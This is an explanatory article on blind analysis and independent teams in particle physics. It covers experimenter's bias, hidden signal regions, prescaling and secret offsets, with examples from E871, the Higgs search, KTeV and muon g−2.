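# Blind analysis and separate independent teams as safeguards in large research collaborations

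## What goes wrong when analysts can see the answer?

Large research collaborations use blind analysis and separate independent teams to protect results from the expectations and mistakes of the people who compute them. Particle physicists have increasingly used blind analysis since about 1990, and the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which published the first image of a black hole in 2019, relied on separate teams. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether the two procedures still work when an AI system designs and runs the analysis. A researcher who can watch the answer change while still choosing the method may unintentionally choose the one that gives the expected answer, and blind analysis is meant to prevent this.

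### Events, cuts and sigma

Most of the vocabulary comes from particle physics. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, protons collide about a billion times a second inside each of the two biggest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. The detectors' electronics can record at most about a thousand of those per second. An event is one collision and everything that comes out of it.

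Most recorded events are irrelevant to what a given group of physicists is looking for, so the group applies cuts, which are rules for keeping some events and discarding others. A simple cut might keep only events that contain an electron and a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) of opposite charge. The signal is the set of events that the process they are looking for would produce, and the background is the set of events from other processes that also pass the cuts. The signal region is the part of the data where the signal would appear, such as a narrow range of masses around the predicted mass of a new particle. The physicists count the events there, subtract the expected background, and see whether anything remains.

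Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, distinguish a measurement's error, its distance from the unknown true value, from its uncertainty, the physicists' estimate of how large that error might be. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance. If theory predicts 900 background events, the count will typically differ from that by about 30, the square root of 900, and more data make this scatter smaller relative to the count. Systematic effects push every repetition the same way, so repeating the measurement does not expose them. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives an example from LEP, the collider that previously occupied the LHC's tunnel. For five years, nobody there considered that current leaking from the local electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field, which affected the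 measured mass of a particle called the Z boson.

Physicists state the strength of a signal in sigma, or standard deviations, which measure how far the count lies above the expected background relative to the typical scatter. By convention, 3 sigma counts as "evidence" and 5 sigma as a "discovery". Background alone would produce a 5-sigma excess about once in 3.5 million tries. The threshold protects against little besides chance, since an overlooked systematic error can produce a false discovery at any level of significance, as Junk and Lyons point out.

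ATLAS and CMS each have more than 3,000 physicists, nearly all of whom sign the papers. The ATLAS detector has about 100 million readout channels. No member can recheck every step from those channels to a published number, so members rely on procedures. Dedicated calibration groups work out how well the detector measures energies and identifies particles, and they supply the same corrections to everybody. This saves labour and makes it harder for a group to skew the calibration towards a result it hopes for. Each institute must read and comment on a quota of draft papers, because nobody reads them all. At CDF, a detector at the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, a working group heard every analysis at least twice before the collaboration could release the result, and a committee of colleagues who had not worked on the analysis then reviewed the draft.

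Such reviewers can examine code, plots and documentation, but they have a much harder time finding out why an analyst chose one cut value over a neighboring one when both were reasonable.

### Experimenter's bias

Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, defines experimenter's bias as an unintended influence on a measurement towards earlier results or theoretical expectations. This bias arises in the judgement of the person measuring, so physicists cannot estimate it and include it in the systematic uncertainty, as they usually can with other biases, such as an imperfect calibration. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005), conclude that the only option is to use a method that prevents it. They describe three ways it enters: tuning cuts, judging events one at a time, and ending the search for errors once the answer looks right.

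Cut tuning is possible because a wide range of cut values is often defensible. Analysts normally place a cut where it makes the experiment most sensitive, removing much background but little signal, and very often the sensitivity hardly changes over a wide range of values. The measured result does change over that range, because each small shift of the cut lets a few events in or out, and the changes can be as large as the statistical uncertainty. An analyst who sees the result at every setting can end up at a favourable one and still have a good reason for it.

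Judging individual events does the most damage in searches for rare processes, where a result may rest on a handful of events or even one. A physicist who looks closely enough can find something odd about nearly any event. They can use that oddity to justify discarding an unwelcome event, which makes the experiment seem to rule out more than it does, or overlook it in a welcome event and create a false signal. Klein and Roodman call this perhaps the most dangerous form of the bias, and the physicists of E791, a search for a forbidden particle decay at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had good reason to work blind because of it.

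Analysts who can see the answer can also bias it by choosing which periods of data-taking to keep. In the 1960s, experimenters reported with very high significance that the mass peak of a particle called the A2 was split in two, and theorists tried to explain why. Oser (2010) recounts in *Blind Analyses* that the experimenters had discarded entire runs in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complex that they could always find some fault in a run to justify dropping it.

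Klein and Roodman think stopping bias is probably the most common kind of bias in nuclear and particle physics. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how it happens. The experimenter compares the new result with accepted theory or other experiments. If they disagree, the experimenter looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Each correction may be right, but the experimenter stops looking once the results agree. Mistakes that push the result away from the expected value are therefore searched for thoroughly, while mistakes that push it towards that value survive.

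Nichols and Hull's early measurement of the pressure of light looks like an example of this. Their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Bell and Green later rechecked the calculations and found a wrong physical constant, logarithms to base ten where the formula needed base *e*, and several unit errors. Correcting these mistakes put the result 10% away from the theory. Nichols and Hull would presumably have rechecked their calculations if the mistakes had made the result disagree with the theory.

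### Ten cuts and a false signal

The bias in each decision can be very small. Klein and Roodman work through a search that starts with 2,500 events in the signal region, all background, and applies ten cuts in sequence. Each cut truly keeps 90% of the background.

After ten cuts, the fraction left should be 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.349. That is about 872 events, with a typical chance scatter of the square root of 872, or about 29.5.

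Now suppose that the analyst chose the cut values while watching the signal region, and that each cut as a result keeps on average 1% more events there than it should: 90.9% instead of 90%. The small excesses multiply. Ten factors of 1.01 make 1.105, so about 963 events survive where the physicists expect 872. In general, for ten cuts with an average bias factor *r* and an expected background *B*,

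apparent significance = (*r*¹⁰ − 1) × √*B*

and here 0.105 × 29.5 comes to about 3.1 sigma. By the field's own convention this is evidence for a new effect, and there is no effect.

The excess arises only because the analyst chose the cut values using one set of data and then searched the same data. Applied to a fresh set, these cuts would keep 90% of the background on average and the excess would vanish, but most experiments have only one set.

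Klein and Roodman themselves say that a 1% bias on every cut is not necessarily easy to reach. The first cut keeps 2,250 of the 2,500 events, and chance moves that number by only about 15, or 0.7%. To reach 1%, the analyst would have to tune hard, start with a lucky upward fluctuation, or cut where a small shift changes the count a great deal.

Oser reports a simulation that better represents ordinary carelessness. An imaginary graduate student has about 2,500 events and ten cuts. The student's simulations put the best value of each cut near 0.90 but don't show whether 0.88 or 0.92 is better, so he takes whichever value in that range makes the signal largest. On 1,000 simulated data sets that contained only background, this procedure produced an average signal of 1.1 sigma, where an honest one would average zero. That distortion is about a third of the one in the worked example. But the share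 of data sets showing 3 sigma or more rose from 0.2% to 4.5%, so a collaboration that ran a hundred searches this way should expect four or five cases of false "evidence".

### Does the bias appear in past measurements?

For a real example, physicists usually turn first to measurements of the speed of light. Over about a century, the experimental uncertainty shrank by a factor of 100,000. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 agree well with one another, but all are too low by about 17 kilometres per second. That is only 0.006% of the speed of light, but several times the uncertainty that some of the experimenters claimed. In a 1957 post-mortem, which Klein and Roodman quote, the physicist R. T. Birge guessed at one cause: the investigator keeps looking for errors "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

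According to Jeng, Henrion and Fischhoff plotted the published values of physical constants by year and found that values for a given constant cluster around one number for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes this largely to peer pressure, a reluctance to present results that contradict what everyone seems to know.

Klein and Roodman looked for the pattern in more recent particle physics. They examined measurements of four quantities: the lifetime of the neutron, the lifetime of the short-lived K-short particle, the mass of the Lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. They compared each measurement with the published average at the time, and then with the much more precise average of 2004. They measured the agreement using chi-squared, which is calculated by dividing each measurement's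 distance from the reference value by the measurement's stated uncertainty, squaring the results, and adding them up. If the measurements scatter around the reference value only by chance, and the stated uncertainties are right, chi-squared should be close to the number of "degrees of freedom", which is roughly the number of measurements.

The measurements had a chi-squared of 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom when compared with the earlier averages, and 249.7 for about 82 when compared with the final averages. They were therefore closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what turned out to be true. But 131.2 is still well above 83, so the experimenters were not simply copying earlier results. The review calls the effect "not striking" and acknowledges that the choice of quantities was selective.

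It also allows for innocent explanations. Several groups may have used the same technique and neglected the same systematic effect, or a physical correction may have gone unrecognised for years and then moved every value at once. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, makes a similar argument. The large shifts in the four histories coincide with large gains in accuracy, which he takes to indicate a radical change of technique, and he sees no evident bias in them. The objection is a good one for these four quantities, because a flaw shared by the old methods would produce the same pattern. It is weaker for the speed of light in the 1930s, where the low values came from different techniques.

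Bailey compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that physics results agree better when they are published close together in time, while medical results show no such pattern. He attributes this to expectations or common methods but cannot tell which. His data also include comparisons between laboratories that measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results. In those comparisons, 12% of pairs of results differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. Bailey thinks physicists would disagree more if they did not know what to expect. But his laboratory comparisons range from mass standards to genetic contamination of food, and some of these things may simply be harder to measure.

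Results can also agree suspiciously well. Roodman cites 14 measurements of the ratio of two particle lifetimes with a chi-squared of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. Measurements with correct uncertainties would agree that closely only 1.5% of the time. Measurements of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, show a similar pattern. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) finds that in about 2001, when a prominent project using the Hubble Space Telescope published its value, published distances began to cluster too tightly. The paper notes that an investigator can easily pick inputs, consciously or not, that return a figure near the popular one. Overestimated uncertainties would also make results agree too well, but they would less readily explain a sudden change around one publication.

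Cases are more telling when the same people measured the same thing twice and only their knowledge of the answer had changed. Jeng describes one that comes close. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a number that relates the magnetism of iron to the rotation of its electrons. Their model predicted 1, and they obtained 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after he heard of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

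The other case went from an open analysis to a blind one. Around 1980 William Fairbank's group at Stanford reported electric charges on small niobium spheres of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge, very close to the thirds that free quarks would produce. Other laboratories found no free quarks. The group then did its calculations with an unknown number added to the data, and subtracted that number only at the end. This time the charges came out at +0.189 and +0.253, which did not match the pattern of thirds or fit any major theory. So few values cannot settle how much of the first result was due to bias.

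### Dunnington's angle

Klein and Roodman argue that physicists can remove even the possibility of bias, though they do not claim that the historical record proves it occurred. Their model is Frank Dunnington's 1932 measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, for which earlier experiments had given widely different values. In his apparatus, the answer was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector, which had to be about 340 degrees. Dunnington asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees, but not exactly. Not knowing the angle to within one degree made the answer uncertain by 0.3%, so he could take all his data, study every correction and decide when he was finished without knowing where the result would fall. He measured the angle and put it into the formula only when he was ready to publish. He warned in the paper that "it is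 easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value."

Not knowing the angle protected Dunnington from his own expectations, but it would not have helped him find a mistake in his formula. To catch that kind of error, a collaboration needs someone else to do the work again. In a blind analysis, the analysts do not learn the answer until they have fixed their method. Separate teams analyse the same data and have no contact until they have submitted their results.

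## How is a signal region hidden until the cuts are fixed?

Dunnington could hide a single angle from himself, but the result of a search for a rare decay is a count of events, and anyone who can see the events can count them. Analysts therefore usually remove the events in the signal region from the data until they have settled everything else. Klein and Roodman call this the hidden signal box and recommend it for most searches for rare decays of known particles.

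### From the hidden region to the count

To decide which events to hide, the analysts first simulate the signal, see where the simulated events fall, usually in two measured quantities such as a mass and a momentum, and draw a box around them. The box should be somewhat larger than the region in which they expect to count events at the end. They can shrink it later without having seen anything inside, but enlarging it would take in events they have already studied. Harrison points out in *Blind Analysis* that the margin also keeps badly measured signal events out of the visible data. His examples come largely from BaBar, an experiment at the SLAC laboratory in California that studied particles called B mesons. The analysts apply the box as an additional, temporary cut that removes every event inside it from the files and plots they work with.

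Next, the analysts choose the other cuts. For each possible setting, they use simulation to estimate the number of signal events *S* that would survive, and they estimate the background *B* from the sidebands, the visible data next to the box. They often choose the setting that maximizes the expected significance, *S*/√(*S* + *B*), which they can calculate without using any event in the box.

Tuning cuts on sidebands can introduce its own bias, because the analyst may settle on values that happen to remove unusually many sideband events. The same cuts will remove a smaller share of the background inside the box, so the predicted background comes out too low and a false excess appears. Harrison's remedy is to tune the cuts on, for example, half of the sideband and simulated data, and to use the other half to work out the background and the fraction of signal that survives.

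Suppose, for example, that the sidebands are together four times as wide as the signal region and that the background is spread evenly. With all cuts fixed, the analysts count 40 events in the sidebands, so they expect 40/4 = 10 background events in the signal region. Chance typically shifts a count of 40 by about √40, or 6.3, so the uncertainty on the expected background is a quarter of that, or 1.6. The analysts write down 10 ± 1.6, freeze the method and obtain permission to unblind. They then remove the filter and count 18 events in the signal region.

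significance = (18 − 10) / √(10 + 1.6²) = 8 / 3.5 ≈ 2.3 sigma

The 10 under the square root accounts for chance scatter in the signal region, and the 1.6² accounts for the uncertainty of the prediction. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation for such small counts gives about 1.9 sigma. Both results are below the 3 sigma that physicists call evidence.

Suppose an analyst now proposes a slightly tighter cut, which removes 10% of the background. Before the box was opened, this would have done no harm, because nobody could have known which events in the box it would remove. Now the analyst can see all 18. If they are all background, the chance that such a cut removes none of them is 0.9 to the 18th power, or 15%. Among a dozen unrelated and equally defensible cuts of this size, about two will leave all 18 in place. Applying both reduces the sidebands to about 32 events and the prediction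 to 8 ± 1.4, while the count stays at 18. The same formula now gives 3.2 sigma.

### A forbidden kaon decay

As far as Roodman knows, E791 at Brookhaven was the first experiment to hide a signal region, around 1990, though others had discussed the idea at least ten years earlier. E791 looked for the decay of a neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, does not allow this decay. The experiment could detect it even if it happened only about once in 10¹¹ kaon decays, so a single event might have looked like new physics.

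The E791 physicists defined their box by two quantities. The combined mass of the muon and the electron should equal the kaon's mass, and their combined momentum sideways to the kaon beam should be close to zero. Most of the background came from an ordinary decay of the kaon into a pion, an electron and an unseen neutrino, after which the pion turns into a muon in flight. The neutrino carries away energy, so the combined mass usually comes out too low. The physicists tuned their cuts on events with large sideways momentum, then opened the box and found it empty. Arisaka and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Improved upper limit on the branching ratio*, with 90% confidence, that fewer than 3.9 in 10¹¹ kaons decay into a muon and an electron.

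A successor experiment, E871, repeated the search at Brookhaven with data from 1995 and 1996. *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation* (Ambrose, Arroyo and colleagues, 1998) describes each step with its numbers. The kaon's mass is about 498 MeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. The team hid events with a combined mass between 490 and 505 MeV and a small sideways momentum. The hidden mass range extended about five times the detector's typical measurement error on each side of the kaon's mass.

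If the detector measured everything correctly, the ordinary decay could not produce a combined mass above 489.3 MeV, just outside the hidden region. But the team found background events at higher masses among the data they were allowed to see. Simulations indicated that an electron occasionally bounced off the window of the vacuum tank or the first tracking detector, which widened the angle between the two tracks and raised the calculated mass. The team expected about one such event in the signal region, so they added cuts to reject events in which the muon and the electron had very unequal momenta or too much sideways momentum in one direction. They then adjusted all the cuts together until they expected only 0.1 events from this source. Reducing the background by another factor of ten would have removed half of any signal.

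They fixed the final signal region only after this. It was smaller than the hidden one and tighter below the kaon's mass, where there was more background. They reran the analysis on all the data and found no events in the region. The new limit, 4.7 in 10¹², was about an eighth of E791's.

Working blind made the added cuts more credible because the team found the problem in the visible data and corrected it before they knew whether the correction would eliminate a discovery. Had they opened the region first, seen one event with unequal momenta and then introduced a cut that removed it, readers could not have told whether the cut corrected a real problem or was chosen to remove that event.

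### Two conditions

Hiding the signal region works only if physicists know in advance where the signal would appear and can estimate the background there without looking inside. Searches for rare decays of known particles usually meet both conditions. Klein and Roodman's examples include the decay of a B⁰ meson into two muons, whose combined mass must equal the known mass of the B⁰. The LHCb collaboration published the first single-experiment evidence for this decay in *Evidence for the decay B⁰ → μ⁺μ⁻* (2026).

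Analysts who use sidebands in two quantities to estimate the background in the signal region generally assume that the quantities are uncorrelated, so that the background has the same shape in one whatever the value of the other. Harrison advises checking this assumption with simulation. Sometimes the sidebands are not enough. LUX, a search for dark matter in a tank of liquid xenon, had so few background events that its physicists needed to examine them all to understand their origin. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports that they therefore left the signal region visible and mixed fake events into the data.

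Physicists at XENONnT, a larger xenon detector in Italy, searched for light dark-matter particles using only the electrons that a collision frees from xenon atoms. *Light Dark Matter Search with 7.8 Tonne-Year of Ionization-Only Data in XENONnT* (2026) describes how they kept the science data blind while they tested their model of instrumental background on calibration data from radon-220, a radioactive gas. They could look at the calibration data freely because those data could not reveal the result of the search. They then unblinded the science data and found that the events matched the background model.

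A search for a particle of unknown mass has no single signal region to hide. *First Displaced Vertex Search for Electroproduced Dark-Sector Strongly Interacting Massive Particles* (2025) describes such a search by the HPS experiment, which looked for particles of a hypothetical "dark sector" that an electron beam might produce. For each mass in the range, the physicists predicted the background from sidebands above and below that mass and compared the prediction with the count. Data in the signal region for one mass also serve as a sideband for neighbouring masses, so hiding every possible signal region at once would leave little data from which to predict the background.

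This is unfortunate, because Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to experimenter's bias. Harrison gives an example from 1984, when the Crystal Ball collaboration reported a new particle, the zeta, with a mass of about 8.3 GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV). The evidence was a peak in photon energies. The physicists had chosen their cuts while looking at the data, and some of the cuts looked very arbitrary. When they removed the most effective one, the peak vanished. By then the supposed mass was known, so the collaboration could analyse a second batch of data blind, and it found no zeta.

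### The Higgs search of 2012

The search for the Higgs boson followed the same sequence but ended differently. The Standard Model predicted the particle but not its mass, and by the end of 2011 earlier searches had left only a narrow range of possible masses. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012) reported an excess of 3.5 sigma near 126 GeV in the 2011 ATLAS data. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012), a later ATLAS analysis of that year's data, reduced the excess to 2.9 sigma. *Combined results of searches for the standard model Higgs boson* (2012) reported a CMS excess of 3.1 sigma at 124 GeV.

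These are "local" figures, which give the significance of an excess at one mass. Both collaborations had searched from 110 to 600 GeV, and a search over so many masses has many chances to find an excess somewhere. Allowing for this reduced the CMS excess to 1.5 sigma and the later ATLAS one to about 1 sigma. The hints were weak evidence, but thousands of physicists now knew where to expect a peak in the next year's data. CMS (2012) said it worked blind because its physicists knew about the excess and might otherwise have chosen cuts for the new data that artificially enhanced it.

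The CMS physicists agreed on the unblinding procedure before the 2012 collisions began. According to CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012), they maximised each analysis's expected sensitivity without looking at masses between 114.4 and 127 GeV. Joe Incandela, who led the collaboration at the time, says in Symmetry's *When was the Higgs actually discovered?* that they covered the interesting region with a patch of simulated data, which they would remove once they trusted the method.

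Review committees inside CMS declared the analyses ready, and on 15 June the analysts showed the hidden region to hundreds of colleagues. After that, they added new data as it passed quality checks but did not change the method. The final excess was 5.0 sigma, compared with the roughly 5.8 expected for a Standard Model Higgs boson of that mass. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012) acknowledges that the collaboration's earlier Higgs analyses had followed "similar but less formal procedures".

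ATLAS hid a signal region only for decays to two W bosons, where unseen neutrinos smear out the Higgs boson's mass peak. *Observation of a New Particle* (2012) describes how the physicists kept the region for Higgs masses between 110 and 140 GeV hidden until their predictions agreed satisfactorily with the counts in control samples, which are data dominated by the main backgrounds. In the two channels where the peak is narrow, decays to two photons and to four electrons or muons, they tuned the analysis on simulation and froze it before looking at the 2012 data. ATLAS's combined result had a significance of 5.9 sigma.

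Both totals include the 2011 data, which the physicists had already seen. CMS followed the blind procedure for the 2011 analyses whose cuts it revised, and ATLAS also revised some of its 2011 cuts, but members of both collaborations already knew where the excess was. Blinding therefore fully protects only the 2012 data. The 2012 data are also the more persuasive part of the discovery, because CMS found the excess again at the same mass, with cuts its physicists had fixed before they looked.

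### Developing the analysis on part of the data

In most searches for new particles, physicists have no earlier excess from which to decide where to put the box. They can instead use data prescaling, which means developing the whole analysis on a small, known fraction of the data, with nothing hidden, and then applying it unchanged to the rest. Because the rest was not used to tune the cuts, a false excess produced by the tuning disappears there. Klein and Roodman consider this the only established method that is readily usable when the mass is unknown.

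Using a small sample of the data to set the cuts depends on three assumptions. The analysts must select the sample without bias, preferably at random, and not, for example, only from periods when the detector was recording unusually many events. The sample must also resemble the remaining data. Parts of the detector fail, the beam changes, and conditions may vary even with the time of day, so the analysts have to draw the sample often enough to capture any variation. Finally, the sample must be large enough to reveal the backgrounds but small enough not to bias the full result.

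The size requirement is almost never strictly met. If the analysts open a tenth of the data and find no background events, they can say with 90% confidence only that the true average for such a sample is below 2.3, so the other nine tenths could still contain about 20. Klein and Roodman advise using the smallest sample that represents the data fairly, then deciding whether the background that might remain is tolerable.

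If the analysts need more than about 30% of the data to measure the background, they should in principle leave that sample out of the final result, to limit the bias from tuning cuts on it. The careless graduate student in Oser's simulation produced a false signal of 1.1 sigma on average. If he had tuned his cuts on only a fraction of the data and then combined it with the untouched remainder, the false signal would have been multiplied by the square root of that fraction. It would have been 0.35 sigma for a tenth of the data, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and 0.6 sigma for 30%.

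Experiments have differed in how much data physicists open before the cuts are fixed. Physicists at LIGO, a gravitational-wave experiment, tuned a search for short bursts on 10% of the data and excluded that portion from the result, although it was well below the 30% mark. Those at MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, opened 0.5% of their data and also used a hidden signal box. For the first publication from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, physicists developed the analysis on 70% of the data and kept back the other 30% to test for gross bias.

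Prescaling alone prevents only the tuning of cuts to chance fluctuations. Analysts know the answer once they have run the method on the remaining data, so stopping bias is still possible.

### Who decides to open the region?

Analysts who apply the filter themselves can also remove it. They may have worked on the measurement for years and be impatient to see the result, and they cannot undo a premature look. Klein and Roodman therefore suggest that a collaboration make unblinding part of its internal review, so that a wider group makes the decision.

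BaBar's members had reservations about blind analysis at first, but it became their standard method. Before unblinding, the analysts normally presented their work to a group of colleagues working on related measurements. Harrison lists what they had to show:

- how they had chosen the cuts and studied the background
- how many background events they expected in the signal box
- what fraction of signal events would survive the cuts
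- how sensitive the measurement should be
- how large they estimated the systematic errors to be

The analysts then asked for permission to open the box. They made any changes resulting from the review while the result was still hidden, and unblinded only when the group or an internal review committee was satisfied. For a simple search, opening the box meant counting the events inside it. For the most prominent results, the collaboration might hold an "unblinding party", where someone ran the code in front of everybody.

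Klein and Roodman say this procedure makes the internal review more effective. Reviewers are open to the same bias as analysts, but when the result is hidden, they have to judge the method on its merits. The presentation also records the predicted background, so the analysts cannot quietly revise it after seeing the count.

However, the reviewers cannot check for a background that nobody has thought of. If the E871 physicists had not noticed the scattered electrons in their visible data, they would have predicted too little background, and a committee could have approved the unblinding in good faith.

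## How is a number hidden when analysts must see all the data?

Hiding the signal region suits searches in which physicists expect few events or none. In a precise measurement of a known process, signal events may make up most of the data, and physicists have to study them to learn how many such events the detector misses and how well the cuts reject background. Klein and Roodman say physicists should not hide signal events they need for these checks. Instead, they can hide the numerical result, or a quantity needed to calculate it. This works best when the experiment measures a single number that does not depend directly on how many events it recorded.

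Dunnington's unmeasured angle was a quantity of this kind, and small laboratory experiments can still use his method. In 1985 a group at the University of California at Irvine tested Newton's law of gravity by balancing the pull of a 43-gram mass 5 centimetres away against that of two 7.3-kilogram masses 105 centimetres away. They were looking for departures from the law as small as one part in 10,000. The group knew the small mass only to 1%, and someone outside the collaboration kept the exact figure until the analysis was complete. They did this to avoid stopping bias, which they called a "slackening of analysis effort". They later improved the analysis but still published the result from before the improvements.

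Most modern detectors are so complex that no single part determines the answer. Physicists also need the calibrations while they work, so they usually put the unknown number into the software.

### A secret constant and a secret sign

KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab, was the first to do so. Its physicists measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of neutral kaons. These particles come in a long-lived kind, K_L, and a short-lived kind, K_S, and both can decay into two neutral pions or two charged ones. The quantity KTeV measured, ε′/ε, follows from the rates of the four decays:

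[rate(K_L → π⁰π⁰) / rate(K_S → π⁰π⁰)] ÷ [rate(K_L → π⁺π⁻) / rate(K_S → π⁺π⁻)] = 1 − 6 × ε′/ε

Theorists' estimates of ε′/ε ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 15 ten-thousandths. Two earlier experiments, each with an uncertainty of about 7 ten-thousandths, disagreed by 2.5 sigma. KTeV aimed for an uncertainty of 1 or 2 ten-thousandths. Its physicists therefore had to correct the ratio of K_L to K_S events by about 10% for decays that the detector missed. They needed the corrected ratio to be accurate to one part in a thousand, because an error of that size shifts ε′/ε by about 1.7 ten-thousandths.

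Corrections this delicate left plenty of room for experimenter's bias, so the fitting program printed a different number:

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + *C*

A random-number generator chose the sign and the constant *C*, and the physicists did not look at either. It drew *C* from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 0.006, much wider than the range of the predictions. Klein and Roodman recommend a spread wide enough to cover earlier measurements and theory, because a small offset would still give the analysts a good idea of the answer.

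Suppose the unblinded result is 15, *C* is 40 and the sign is negative, with all values in ten-thousandths. The program prints 25. A physicist then improves a correction, which raises the unblinded result to 17, and the program prints 23. The physicist can see that the result moved by 2 and compare that with the uncertainty, but cannot tell whether the unblinded result went up or down. With the constant alone, the program would have printed 55 and then 57, and anyone hoping for a large value would have known that the correction had raised the result.

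The KTeV physicists had to remove the secret sign before the constant because they could not fully evaluate the systematic errors while the sign was hidden. For example, a physicist who knows that a certain detector fault should raise the result cannot check the direction of the shift without knowing the sign. They kept the constant in place until one week before they announced the result. Until then they could not form the double ratio, but this hardly hampered them because they analysed the charged and neutral decays almost separately.

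Hidden offsets also allow two groups to analyse the same data without learning each other's results. Each group starts with its own secret constant. If their true values are 15 and 18, their constants are 40 and −22, and neither value has its sign flipped, their programs print 55 and −4. Comparing these numbers doesn't tell the groups whether their results agree, so neither can stop looking for errors just because it has matched the other. When both have finished, they switch to a common constant, such as 31, and the programs print 46 and 49. The groups can then see that their results differ by 3 and look for the cause, still without knowing which result is closer to the theoretical prediction.

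### Plots that give the answer away

An offset hides the number that a program prints, but physicists also look at plots. Physicists at BaBar, the B-meson experiment at SLAC, wanted to measure sin2β, which describes how differently B⁰ mesons and their antiparticles decay. Other measurements had led them to expect a value of about 0.7. The B mesons came in pairs, and the physicists used the decay of one to label the other as a B⁰ or an anti-B⁰. They plotted the time between the two decays, which is negative if the labelled meson decays first.

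If matter and antimatter behaved alike, the plots for the two labels would coincide and be symmetric around zero. Otherwise, one plot leans towards positive times and the other towards negative times, and anyone who sees them can read off the sign and rough size of the effect. But the physicists needed the plots to check that their fitted curve described the data.

Roodman describes how the physicists altered the times in the plots but used the true times in the fit. They reversed the time axis for one of the two labels, so that both plots leaned the same way. They then added an unknown offset to all the times, and a secret sign, so that nobody could tell where zero was. The remaining shape still contained some information in principle, but with a limited number of events, chance scatter obscured it. Drawing the smooth fitted curve over the data would also have shown the asymmetry, so they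 plotted the differences between the data and the curve instead.

After two rounds of the measurement, the analysts realised they could plot all the events together, without labels. The two asymmetries cancelled in the combined plot, which was good enough for checking the fit.

### Muon g−2: half an answer each

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength physicists describe with a number called *g*. In the simplest theory, *g* is exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon make *g* slightly larger, and the fractional excess, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, is about 0.00117. Unknown particles would contribute too, so a difference between the measured *a* and the value calculated from the Standard Model could be a sign of new physics.

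To measure *a*, physicists store muons in a ring with a uniform magnetic field. The direction of a muon's spin turns slightly faster than the muon goes round, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to *a* and to the strength of the field. The physicists determine the field from the frequency at which protons resonate in it. They therefore need two frequencies:

*a* = (muon frequency / proton frequency) × constants known from other experiments

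In *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.7 ppm*, Bennett, Bousquet and colleagues used Brookhaven data from 2000. One group analysed the muon frequency and another the proton frequency. Each added its own secret offset, so they could discuss their work freely, and they combined the two results only when both had finished. Klein and Roodman do not normally count separate groups as a form of blind analysis, because each group can usually calculate a meaningful answer. They make an exception here because neither group could do so alone.

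Brookhaven's final result had an uncertainty of 540 parts per billion. Its disagreement with the Standard Model grew to about 3.5 sigma as theorists improved their calculations. A new collaboration at Fermilab set out to measure *a* four times more precisely. Everyone in it knew both the Brookhaven value and the prediction, so they could have been biased towards either.

The Fermilab physicists hid the answer before they recorded any data. Detectors around the inside of the ring record positrons from decaying muons, and the rate of high-energy positrons rises and falls at the muon frequency. The timing depends on a master clock that should tick 40 million times a second. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, report that the clock instead ran at a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz. If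 it ran at 39.998 megahertz, 40 million ticks would last 1.00005 seconds, and an analyst who took them for one second would calculate a muon frequency 50 parts per million too high. Across the permitted range, the error could be anything from 25 to 75 parts per million, a span about 90 times as wide as Brookhaven's uncertainty. Analysts could not undo this by editing a program, because the recorded times themselves were wrong.

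People with no part in the analysis kept the clock's frequency secret. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, thank Greg Bock, Joe Lykken and Rick Ford, who worked at Fermilab but outside the collaboration, for setting the clock and monitoring its stability. Drift in the clock would have spoiled the measurement, so the physicists checked for it by comparing the clock with a second secret clock, without learning either frequency.

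The analysts added a second layer of blinding in software. Five teams worked on the muon frequency, each with its own secret offset. Four reconstructed individual positrons, and the fifth used the total energy in the detectors. Two more teams analysed the magnetic field with separate code, also blind. After independent reviewers had examined each completed muon analysis, the teams switched to a common offset and compared results. This exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that made up the final average. Each team could now see the others' results and might have been tempted to move towards them, but the corrections changed the results by only a few parts per billion, compared with a statistical uncertainty of 114.

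While working on the new data, the collaboration also found three corrections to its earlier results, which had come from blind analyses too. One fixed a sign error. All three happened to shift the results in the same direction, and together they changed the result based on the 2019 and 2020 data by 98 parts per billion, about half its published uncertainty. Blinding had not prevented these mistakes, but the physicists settled the corrections before they unblinded the new data, so they could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

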